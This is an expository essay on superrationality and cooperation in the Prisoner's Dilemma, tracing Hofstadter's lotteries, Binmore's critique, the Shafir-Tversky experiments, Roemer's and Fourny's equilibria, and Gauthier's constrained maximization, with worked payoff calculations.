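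A player who rolls the wrong number still has a strong reason to reply. If the other nineteen abide by their dice, he has a 38% chance of being the only one to reply, and no chance if he stays out. Hofstadter answered that a person who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. He imagined a button for anyone who doubted their own willpower, which would roll the die and then send or withhold the reply automatically. The button is a commitment device of the kind Schelling described, and Hofstadter thought superrational players could do without it. By their own reasoning, if one of them is right to reply after a bad roll, so are all the others, and all twenty would reply.

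The same method works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is greatest when *p* is 1, so certain cooperation is best. But this depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, each player would expect 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which is greatest when *p* is 2/3. Each would then expect about 3.67, more than the 3 from certain cooperation, because a lone defection would give the two players an average of 5. Hofstadter's letter included a version with a stronger temptation to defect, and he left readers to work out whether a die would help there.

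### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended the June column with a real lottery. Anyone could enter by sending in a postcard with a positive integer on it, and the integer would be their number of entries. A larger number gave a better chance of winning but also shrank the prize, which was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each had sent in a single entry, the prize would have been $100. He calculated that each should instead have rolled a die with 6,667 faces and entered once only if one chosen face came up. One or two entries would then have been likely, with about a 22% chance of none, and the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

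More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, and Hofstadter scoffed at the many senders who thought that made them cooperators. Thirty-three people asked for a million entries, nine for a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) and fourteen for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Others filled their cards with nines or exclamation marks, or defined numbers so large that Hofstadter doubted whether anyone could tell which was the largest. The prize was effectively zero, and because Hofstadter had expected this, he had felt sure the magazine's money was safe.

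A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled a die and stayed out. No one knows how many others did so without writing, so the postcards can't show how common superrational behaviour was, but they do show that it gives little protection when one person can ruin the result. In the first experiment, the six cooperators among twenty players still earned $15 each, whereas in the lottery a single entry of a googolplex reduced the prize to almost nothing for everyone.

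### How alike the players must be

Hofstadter's argument assumes that the players are certain to choose alike, but a weaker version assumes only that they probably will. The calculation for Lewis's imperfect replicas then applies, and cooperating has the higher conditional expected value only if *q*, the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If your choices match, cooperating gets you 2 more than defecting (3 instead of 1). If they don't match, it gets you 5 less (0 instead of 5). The odds of a match must therefore be better than 5 to 2. In any Prisoner's Dilemma the loss from a mismatch is larger than the gain from a match, so the threshold is always above one half. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, happens to get the same threshold with prison terms of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years, because cooperating saves four years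 if the choices match and adds ten if they don't.

Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have made the same choice only about 56% of the time. On that evidence, even someone who accepts this way of calculating should have defected against them, unless he had a special reason to think they would reason as he did.

A causal theorist rejects the calculation whatever the value of *q* because, as in Newcomb's problem, she assigns the same probability to the other player's cooperation whichever option she considers. If that probability is *r*, defecting is worth 1 + *r* more than cooperating, for any *r*. Hofstadter agreed that anyone who believes her decision is independent of the others' should defect, but he denied that superrational players are independent in the relevant sense. Fourny (2017) therefore groups them with one-boxers, in a line of game theory that drops Nash's assumption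 of independent choices.

Collins argues that the 71% threshold rests on the false assumption that one prisoner's decision is conditional on the other's, when the two are causally independent. But decisions can be causally independent and still be evidence of each other, as the two students' answers are. A causal theorist would do better to grant that *q* may be close to 1 but insist that it is the wrong number to act on, because it measures what your choice reveals, not what it causes. Collins also argues that a prisoner who has decided to stay silent, expecting her partner to do the same, could save herself a year by switching. Hofstadter meant his story of the two concerts to answer this argument, since once she had switched, she would have no reason to keep expecting her partner to stay silent.

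Thinking of oneself as typical can also prevent cooperation. The mathematician Bob Wolf, who had argued with Hofstadter in favour of defecting, invented a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody gains by being the only one to defect. Yet holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to do so.

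Hofstadter would have held back without hesitation, while Wolf would have pushed. But Hofstadter worried about a process he called "reverberant doubt". You suspect that one of the twenty might waver, which makes you waver a little too. If you are typical, then everyone is wavering a little, so someone is much more likely to push, and you had better push too. He added that quick thinkers would reach this point sooner than slow ones.

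### What Hofstadter left open

Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, as LessWrong's entry on the subject points out. He conveyed the idea through the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few other examples, and Yudkowsky later shared its core intuition. The players in these examples have the same options and payoffs, so when they all make the same choice, a single number measures how well it turns out for each of them.

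Without that symmetry, it isn't clear what superrational players should do. Two superrational drivers playing Chicken for the payoffs given earlier would both swerve and get 3 each. If one of them had a much heavier car and would lose 2 in a crash instead of 10, the drivers would no longer face the same problem, so neither could predict the other's choice by working out his own. They might look for a pair of choices that is best for both of them together, but they would then need a way to weigh one driver's gains against the other's, and Hofstadter offered none.

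He also gave no rule for dealing with strangers who might not be superrational. In his postscript he imagined "Type I" societies, whose members think it rational to cooperate in a one-shot game with other members of Type I societies, and "Type II" societies, whose members never think so. One can extend the argument to a player who can't tell which type she is facing. Let *s* be the share of superrational players in the population, and suppose everyone else always defects. The superrational players share the same uncertainty, so they will all make the same choice. Cooperating gives each of them 3*s* on average and defecting gives 1, so they should cooperate if *s* is above one third. If everyone else always cooperated, the figures would be 3 and 5 − 4*s*, and they should cooperate only if *s* was above one half. A superrational player therefore needs to know how the others behave as well as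 how many of them there are.

Hofstadter hoped that Type I societies would outlast the rest. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued the opposite, that "conscience is self-eliminating", because people who restrain themselves for the common good have fewer children than those who don't. Hofstadter answered that selection would eventually act on whole societies. Even if he was right, a person living among defectors might still have no reason to cooperate with them.

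The hardest problem he left is how a player can recognize that the other is reasoning in the same way. Howard observed that the dominance argument works against any opponent, whereas Rapoport's argument requires a player to know that the opponent is rational and very similar to himself. Hofstadter tried to guarantee this through the wording of his letter. He saw a choice between two unanimous outcomes, but Nagel read the letter and saw a choice between two acts, with everyone else's choice already fixed. A closer physical resemblance would not have settled the matter for everyone either. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect against his twin or even his clone, and wavered only about his mirror image. The argument from symmetry depends on whether the other player will use the same reasoning on this problem, and people can't inspect each other's reasoning. Howard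 got around this by replacing the people with computer programs and giving each one the other's text to read.

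## Why game theorists rejected the argument from symmetry

Most game theorists thought you should defect even if you were certain that the other player reasoned exactly as you do. Howard calls dominance the most powerful reason to defect. Another reason is that defecting guarantees you at least 1, whereas cooperating may get you 0.

The dominance argument applies to identical players as much as to strangers. Even if two rational players are bound to choose alike, it doesn't follow that the other player *would* choose differently if you did. Similarly, if you stop one of two accurate clocks, the other will still strike noon.

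### The fallacy of the twins

The economist Ken Binmore, who had modelled players as computing machines in 1987, became the best-known critic of the argument from symmetry. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1*, subtitled *Playing Fair* (1994), he criticized recent attempts to bring game theory into social and political philosophy. He called the argument from symmetry "the fallacy of the twins". It goes wrong in the move from what the players will do to what they would do:

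1. Rational players in the same position will make the same choice.
2. So whatever I choose, the other player will choose too.
3. So I am choosing between 3 for each of us and 1 for each of us.
4. So I should cooperate.

An orthodox game theorist can accept step 1, since she expects both players to defect. But step 1 covers only rational choices, while step 2 covers any choice I might make. If defection is the rational choice, cooperating would be a mistake, and step 1 gives no reason to think the other player would make the same mistake.

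Binmore claimed that anyone who argues this way has replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players and four possible outcomes, while Step 3 describes a game with two outcomes and, in effect, one player, whose choice settles both moves. Cooperating is the right choice in that game, but that doesn't make it the right choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compared the argument to his mother's rebuke, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He recalls in the opening section that his silent answer was "I am not everybody; I am just me." He thought Spinoza and Kant had made his mother's mistake. He allowed that what everybody is doing can be a very good reason to do the same. If everyone else drives on the left, for example, so should I. But my reason is that they are already on the left and would stay there even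 if I swerved to the right.

Binmore's view of payoffs makes his position harder to rebut. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) explains that economists assign payoffs to describe what a person consistently chooses, without assuming that players want money or pleasure. If you would rather cooperate with a known cooperator than exploit her, your payoffs are not those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. You can't justify cooperating by adding that you care about the other player, because the payoffs should already include that.

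### Holding the other player's choice fixed

Defenders of symmetry can reply that Binmore's diagnosis assumes what is in dispute. Cooperating is a mistake only if reason requires defection, which is what the players are trying to find out. A player who is still working this out can't treat the other's answer as settled, just as Hofstadter's schoolgirl can't take the boy's answer as given while she is still doing the sum.

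This reply doesn't remove the circularity that Hofstadter admitted. Perhaps the player can't make cooperation the rational choice by preferring 3 to 1, just as the schoolgirl can't make 49 the right answer by preferring it.

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno identifies the premise on which the two sides disagree. He considers a player who believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. The basic definition of rationality requires only that she choose what is best given her preferences and beliefs. By that definition cooperating is rational, so anyone who calls her choice irrational must object to her belief.

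Bonanno represents the belief with two possible states of the world. Both players cooperate in state α, and both defect in state β. The player is in α and believes that she is. To assess her choice, she considers the closest state in which she defects. Since β is the only such state, she concludes that the other player would defect too. She compares a payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation with 1 from mutual defection and is content to cooperate. Her beliefs are logically coherent, because the rules of rational belief revision don't determine which state she should count as closest.

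Orthodox theorists rule out her belief by adding an independence condition: supposing that she acts differently must not change which moves she thinks the other player might make. The philosopher William Harper called causal independence "part of the idealization built into the normal form", or table of payoffs. The disputed premise is therefore that *if I were to choose differently, the other player would still choose as he is going to*. Binmore's side accepts this premise, while those who appeal to symmetry, such as Davis and the political scientist Steven Brams, reject it for players who are enough alike.

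Bonanno retells a comic strip that shows how such suppositions can be read in more than one way. A father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because many of his friends are levelheaded and afraid of heights, and the bridge is more likely to be on fire than all of them are to have gone crazy at once. The father wanted him to hold everything else fixed, but the son revised his beliefs about the bridge. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces a similar choice when she considers changing her move. She can hold the other player's move fixed, which means giving up the assumption that they reason alike, or she can keep that assumption, in which case his move has to change with hers.

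The dominance argument needs the independence condition. Fourny (2017) explains in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass worked out which strategies can still be ruled out without that condition. They rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating could bring as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1, so cooperation survives. Defection survives too. Dropping the condition therefore makes cooperation permissible, but a defender of symmetry needs a further argument to show that it is obligatory.

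### What people do when they know the other's move

Dominance reasoning also relies on the "sure-thing principle", which psychologists can test. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* attributes it to the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if you would prefer an option after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, you should prefer that option when you don't know whether the event happened.

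Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested the principle on the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Eighty Princeton undergraduates played a series of games for money on a computer, each game against a different unseen opponent. Each Prisoner's Dilemma came up three times, scattered among other games. In one round the player knew nothing about the opponent's move, in another she knew that he had defected, and in another she knew that he had cooperated.

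| What the player knew | How often players cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about his move | 37% |

If everyone had followed the sure-thing principle, players would have cooperated without information only in games where they also cooperated after hearing at least one of the two pieces of news, which was at most 19% of the time (3% plus 16%). So in at least 18% of cases, a player cooperated without information but defected whichever piece of news they heard. A wish to be fair doesn't explain this, because it should have made people most willing to cooperate when they knew the opponent had cooperated.

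Shafir and Tversky suggested that many of the players were engaged in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their choice could influence an outcome although they didn't believe that it could. They interpreted behaviour in Newcomb's problem similarly. Tversky and George Quattrone had found something like it in 1984. As Arad describes that study, people taking a medical test chose actions that would indicate a strong heart, even though the actions could not affect their health.

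*The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests a more ordinary explanation, that people are reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. A player might defect against a defector to protect herself and against a cooperator to make more money. When she doesn't know which she faces, neither reason clearly applies, and she may not notice that both lead to the same choice.

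But people don't always overlook dominance. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) gave participants a choice with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma but no other player, and all of them took the dominant option. In the ordinary game with the same payoffs, 28% cooperated. Their cooperation therefore had to do with facing another person.

None of this settles whether the cooperators were irrational. An advocate of superrationality might recommend defecting after learning the other player's move, whichever it was, and cooperating without that knowledge. Once a player has learned the other's move, the two are no longer in the same position, and she has no reason to treat her choice as evidence of his. The sure-thing principle rules out this pattern only if it applies to events that may be correlated with one's own choice, and whether it does is the same dispute over independence.

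The figures also don't show that anyone used the argument from symmetry. Two players who each independently cooperate 37% of the time will make the same choice only about 53% of the time, well below the 71% that an evidential decision theorist would need in order to cooperate with the payoffs used earlier.

### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer thinks that economists have explained human cooperation badly. One standard explanation treats cooperation as a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game in which players punish defectors. If everyone knows when the game will end, nobody has a reason to punish anyone in the last round, so cooperation fails there and then in each earlier round. Roemer considers this approach "Ptolemaic", an overcomplicated attempt to fit cooperation into a theory of something else. Behavioural economists have instead added a sense of fairness to people's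 preferences. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, leaves preferences unchanged and changes how people optimize.

Roemer (2018) contrasts a Nash player, who asks which strategy is best for her given what the others are playing, with a Kantian player, who asks which single strategy she would most like everyone to play. In a **simple Kantian equilibrium**, everyone plays a strategy *s* such that, for every player *i* and alternative *t*, V*ᵢ*(*s*, …, *s*) ≥ V*ᵢ*(*t*, …, *t*), where V*ᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kantian players compare a payoff of 3 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, so they cooperate.

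A second version covers people who start from different positions. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* describes fishers on a lake, where the more everyone fishes, the less each hour brings in. A fisher may multiply his hours by some factor only if he would be happy for everyone to multiply theirs by the same factor. The fishers are in a **multiplicative Kantian equilibrium** when none of them would like everyone's hours to be multiplied by any such factor. As long as all of them fish, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning no one could do better without someone else doing worse.

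Suppose two fishers each catch 12 − *H* fish per hour, where *H* is the total number of hours they both work. In the Nash equilibrium, each works 4 hours and catches 16 fish. If each works 3 hours instead, each catches 18. Either fisher could then catch more if only he worked longer. But if both multiplied their 3 hours by *r*, each would catch 36*r* − 18*r*² fish, which is greatest when *r* is 1, so neither wants both of them to change their hours by the same factor.

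Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that the simple Kantian equilibrium works less well when efficient cooperation requires people to do different jobs. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, for instance, exactly one of the twenty people must reply, which cannot happen if they all make the same choice.

Roemer doesn't need the disputed premise about what the other player would do. Shaviro (2019) says Roemer's Kantian cooperates because it is the right thing to do, without presuming any effect on what others decide. Roemer attributes cooperation to solidarity rather than altruism, because people who recognize that they are in the same boat work together because that is the best way to reach their own goals. This may well describe how cooperators think, but a Kantian who meets a defector gets 0, and Binmore's retort that he is not everybody still needs an answer.

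### Fourny's equilibria

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny keeps the premise that Roemer avoids. His players believe that if they chose differently, the others would too. In a symmetric game, he calls an outcome a **Hofstadter equilibrium** if all the players use the same strategy and no other shared strategy would give them a higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players cooperate. Fourny's players make the same calculation as Roemer's, but they do so because they think outcomes in which players choose differently can't happen.

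Fourny proved that every Hofstadter equilibrium passes Halpern and Pass's tests for players who don't treat one another's choices as fixed. One test requires each player to get at least as much as he could guarantee himself. If everyone uses the best shared strategy, each player gets a payoff of *h*. A player's worst payoff from any strategy is no more than he would get if everyone used it, which is at most *h*. So nobody can guarantee himself more than *h*.

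In 2014, Fourny and colleagues published the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium for games in which players move in turn. It follows a conjecture by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The players foresee the outcome perfectly, so it can't be one that a player who foresaw it would prevent. The equilibrium always exists, is unique and is Pareto efficient.

Fourny's **Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium** extends the idea to simultaneous games, whether or not they are symmetric. To find it, one deletes every outcome that gives some player less than he can guarantee himself, recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, and repeats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee himself 1 by defecting, so the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets 0 are deleted. Cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting only 1, so mutual defection is deleted too, leaving mutual cooperation.

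The procedure does not always produce an answer. In the earlier game of Chicken, each driver can guarantee himself 1 by swerving, which eliminates the crash. Going straight then guarantees 5, but no outcome gives both drivers 5, so the procedure eliminates every outcome. Binmore could also object that these results hold only because Fourny built the dependence between the players into the game.

### The Extropians list in 2006

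On 17 May 2006, the computer scientist Hal Finney explained to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, why he rejected Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Another member, Jef Allbright, had written in a thread about a Singularity conference at Stanford that the idea seemed to capture something missing from standard game theory, and had asked what was wrong with it.

Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, wrote that Hofstadter had failed to convince his own friends and colleagues of the argument. According to Finney, economists rejected it because accepting it would mean they could no longer eliminate dominated strategies, and much of game theory depends on doing so. Finney also argued that rational players never had the option of cooperating, since dominance had already eliminated it, so they would choose alike by both defecting.

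Finney put the least weight on this last argument, which is close to Binmore's, because he was no expert and thought he might be wrong. He relied more on the general lack of support for the idea and on his claim that "20 years later no experts use it". He overstated this, since Davis and Howard had both defended cooperation in academic journals. Still, his post suggests that some futurists had come to think poorly of the idea three years before Yudkowsky sketched timeless decision theory.

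Still, Finney had once acted on it. When Hofstadter announced the Luring Lottery, Finney guessed that 100,000 people would take part and decided to enter with a probability of one in 100,000. He made up a five-digit number, opened a book of random numbers, closed his eyes and put his finger on the page. The numbers didn't match, so he sent no postcard.

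## Gauthier's constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier looked for a reason to cooperate that would not depend on the players being alike. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a self-interested person does best by being someone who keeps agreements with others who do the same, as long as those others can tell what she is like. The argument is part of his attempt to derive morality from rational self-interest. He first works out which rules self-interested people would agree to, and in chapter VI he asks why they would obey those rules. He had published a version of that chapter in 1985, in a collection of papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

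### Hobbes's Foole

Gauthier took his problem from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a state of war, and can escape it only by making agreements and keeping them. Hobbes imagined an objector, "the Foole", who thinks it is sometimes reasonable to break an agreement because doing so benefits him. The hard case for Hobbes is when the other side has already done its part.

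Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, models this case as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0, as before, and the first player has cooperated. The second player gets 3 by keeping the agreement and 5 by breaking it, so she breaks it. The first player foresees this and defects at the start, so each gets 1. People who reason like the Foole therefore can't make agreements that all of them want, including the one that would end the state of war.

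Hobbes replied that nobody survives the state of war without allies, and that nobody will ally with a person who breaks agreements. As Zenzinger reads him, this changes the payoffs, because a player who considers the loss of her allies no longer prefers to cheat. Gauthier thought the reply left the Foole's reasoning intact. Someone who keeps agreements to protect his reputation is still doing whatever benefits him most, and he has no reason to keep one that he can break in secret. Hobbes could also rely on a sovereign to punish cheats, but then everyone has to pay for the sovereign, and they would all do better if they could trust one another without one. According to Gauthier, Hobbes should have said that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when doing so doesn't benefit you, provided that you benefit from being *disposed* to keep it.

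### Straight and constrained maximizers

A **straight maximizer** (Gauthier's "straightforward maximizer") always does what is best for himself at the time, so he keeps an agreement only if he expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

A **constrained maximizer** is willing to follow some joint plans instead of pursuing her own best strategy. She must expect to do at least as well if everyone follows the plan as she would if everyone acted separately, and the plan must give her close to what she would get from a fair bargain. She actually follows it only if she also expects to do better than if nobody cooperated, given how likely she thinks the others are to do their part.

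Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that this definition becomes much simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious joint plan. Suppose a constrained maximizer thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *s*. She expects 3*s* from cooperating and compares it with the 1 she would get from mutual defection, so she cooperates if *s* is above one third. A straight maximizer compares 3*s* with what he would get by defecting, which is more for any *s*, so he always defects.

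A constrained maximizer defects against anyone she expects to defect. She also differs from a straight maximizer who considers long-term consequences. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Both kinds of agent may play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. In the last round, the straight maximizer defects because there is no future cooperation to protect, but the constrained maximizer cooperates if she expects the other player to be a constrained maximizer too.

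It is less clear what happens when two constrained maximizers meet. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other. But as Mintoff explains, it doesn't follow that either of them will cooperate, because they might both hold back, each waiting for a reason to expect cooperation. One could instead define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers, but that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that they look for some other trait that straight maximizers lack, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. This is the trait missing in the Foole, and one can describe it without mentioning constrained maximization. (Peter Danielson took up the same difficulty by writing the players as computer programs.)

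### The argument for transparent agents

Gauthier first supposed that everyone is transparent, so that each agent can see the other's disposition before choosing. He then compared two arguments about which disposition is better. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 1993) describes this as a competition between the two arguments.

The first argument uses dominance reasoning to favour straight maximization. Whatever the other player is going to do, a straight maximizer gets at least as much as a constrained one. Gauthier rejected this argument because it assumes that other people are equally likely to cooperate with you whatever your disposition is. Constrained maximizers won't cooperate with someone they can see is a straight maximizer, so he never gets the chance to exploit them. The payoffs from having each disposition are therefore:

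| | Other is a constrained maximizer | Other is a straight maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **You are a constrained maximizer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **You are a straight maximizer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers, becoming one yields an expected payoff of 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, while becoming a straight maximizer yields 1. Constrained maximization is better whenever there is anyone else to cooperate with, and equally good when there isn't. McClennen notes that a constrained maximizer gains from the opportunities her disposition brings her, not from the choices she then makes. When she cooperates with another constrained maximizer she gets 3, but she would have got 5 by defecting.

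Mintoff identifies two strong assumptions in this argument. One is that straight and constrained maximization are the only dispositions available, or at least that any others are worse. The other is transparency.

### Translucent agents

Gauthier gave an earlier version of the argument in a 1975 paper, and Parfit pointed out that it assumed people are transparent. Real people can hide their dispositions, but not completely. Capraro and Halpern (2016) observe that standard game theory treats players as opaque, whereas a person who decides to defect may look guilty, and professional poker players learn a lot from an opponent's bets and body language. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier instead assumed that people are **translucent**, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty.

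A constrained maximizer may now trust the wrong person, so the argument has to take account of how often this happens. To simplify the sums, Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u″* to each player and mutual defection *u′*, with *u″* greater than *u′*. He then used three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
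- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straight maximizer will fail to recognize him while he recognizes her, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximizer.

In every other case both players defect and get *u′*. A constrained maximizer can therefore count on *u′*, plus whatever she gains by cooperating, minus whatever she loses to exploiters. She meets another constrained maximizer and cooperates with probability *rp*, which gains her *u″* − *u′*. She meets a straight maximizer who exploits her with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, which costs her *u′*. Her expected payoff is

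*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straight maximizer gets *u′* unless he exploits someone. He does this with probability *rq* and gains 1 − *u′* each time, so his expected payoff is

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

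The first term on the right is what a straight maximizer gains by exploiting someone, divided by what each of two constrained maximizers gains by cooperating. It is always more than 1, because a lone defector gets more than a cooperator. So *p* must be greater than *q* in any population, even one where nearly everybody is a constrained maximizer. The second term comes from what constrained maximizers lose when straight maximizers exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

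Suppose that *u″* is 2/3 and *u′* is 1/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so their sum is 1 + 1/*r*. The last column below gives the limit on *q* when constrained maximizers always recognize one another, so that *p* is 1.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* = 1, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 33% |
| 1/4 | 5 | 20% |
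| 1/10 | 11 | 9% |
| 1/100 | 101 | 1% |

When half the population are constrained maximizers, they can tolerate being exploited in almost a third of their encounters with straight maximizers, but they can tolerate hardly any mistakes when only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximizer. The required ratio *p*/*q* also depends on the payoffs. Scaling 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the same way gives a *u″* of 0.6 and a *u′* of 0.2, and when *r* is one half, *p*/*q* needs to exceed only 2.5.

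There is therefore a tipping point. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, so that *p*/*q* is 4.5. With *u″* and *u′* at 2/3 and 1/3 again, constrained maximization is better if *r* is above 2/7, or about 29%. In a population where *r* is one half, a constrained maximizer expects 0.45 and a straight maximizer 0.40. Where *r* is one fifth, a constrained maximizer expects 0.34 and a straight maximizer 0.36. If people adopt whichever disposition has the higher expected utility, constrained maximizers will spread in the first population and die out in the second. A few transparent constrained maximizers could prosper among straight maximizers, but translucent ones can do so only if enough of the population shares their disposition.

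Gauthier concluded that constrained maximizers should try to become better judges of character, since they gain as *p* rises relative to *q*. He also expected societies to teach people to feel guilty about behaving as straight maximizers. But *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) shows that he kept such feelings out of his argument. He wanted to defeat straight maximization without assuming people had an emotional reason to avoid it.

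The calculation leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer trusts another, who mistakes her for a straight maximizer and defects. The first gets 0 and the second gets 1. If each is equally likely to make the mistake, they average 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 from mutual defection. With these payoffs, leaving out this case slightly understates Gauthier's argument.

A more serious problem is that Gauthier treats *r* as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the calculation suits a single agent joining a population of people who simply follow rules. He thinks two rational agents facing each other would both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. The tipping point helps explain why. If I expect other people to be constrained maximizers, I have good reason to become one, but if I expect them to be straight maximizers,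 I have good reason not to, and they must reason the same way about me. Gauthier said that the choice between dispositions was only a device for showing which one is more useful to have, but a disposition's usefulness still depends on the dispositions of other people.

### From the disposition to the act

MacIntosh separates two claims in Gauthier's theory. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with others who have it, and the second is that it is then rational to cooperate. The calculations support only the first. To support the second, Gauthier held that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On his account, a rational agent "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds".

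Kavka and Parfit accepted something like the first claim but not the second. Gauthier needed both, because the Foole asks what to do *after* the other side has performed. If Gauthier told him only that it had been rational to become trustworthy, the Foole could answer that it is now rational to stop. Gauthier also couldn't say that the disposition forces its owner to cooperate, because he wanted people to comply voluntarily and for good reason. His critics concentrated on the step from a rational disposition to a rational act.

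The risk of detection alone can sometimes give a straight maximizer a reason to cooperate, and Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain cooperation in this way. Suppose the other player will defect if she detects that you have decided to defect, and will otherwise cooperate. If the chance of detection is *α*, your expected payoff is 5(1 − *α*) + *α* = 5 − 4*α* from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so you should cooperate if *α* is above one half. This requires no constraint, because cooperating maximizes your expected payoff. But it works only while the other player can still react, so it gives the Foole no reason to keep the agreement once she has moved.

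### Recognition and resemblance

Hofstadter's players cooperate because they expect to think alike, and they need no other information about each other's character. Gauthier's players need to recognize each other as constrained maximizers. Two straight maximizers who are exact copies and can read each other perfectly will both defect, whereas Hofstadter would have them cooperate. If one constrained maximizer was brought up to keep her word and another came to the same disposition by reading philosophy, they will cooperate as long as each recognizes the other's disposition, even if they have little else in common.

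In Gauthier's theory, a person's disposition also has an ordinary causal effect, because other people see it, or signs of it, and treat her accordingly. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the first claim without accepting Hofstadter's argument. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier took the players' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be independent of each other.

The difference is clearest in the Foole's own case, where one player acts first. The argument from symmetry gives the second player no reason to cooperate once she knows that the first has cooperated. A constrained maximizer cooperates anyway, and the first player cooperated because he could tell that she would.

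Gauthier also gave a rule for people in asymmetrical positions, which Hofstadter did not. His principle of "minimax relative concession" requires them to choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. A person's relative concession is the amount she gives up from her claim, divided by the difference between her claim and what she would have without an agreement. Suppose two people would get nothing without an agreement, and the first claims 10 while the second claims 4. If they settle on 5 and 2, each concedes half of her claim. Using relative concessions avoids comparing one person's gains directly with another's. The principle still relies on some symmetry, since Gauthier assumed that a rational bargainer won't expect concessions from others that she wouldn't make in their place.

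### The 2013 revision

Gauthier later replaced constrained maximization with **Pareto optimization** in "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 article marking the anniversary of *Morals by Agreement*. Hurley traces the change in a review of Gauthier's collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*. Gauthier had come to think that the orthodox theory of rational choice was mistaken, and he rejected the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". He found it implausible that people could all act rationally and yet pass up benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off.

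On the new theory, rational agents follow strategies that together produce an outcome that is Pareto-superior to the one they would reach if each made the best reply to the others. One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if at least one person does better in it and nobody does worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, best replies lead to mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-superior to this because both players get more. A lone defection is not, because the player who cooperates gets less. The theory therefore counts cooperation as the rational choice.

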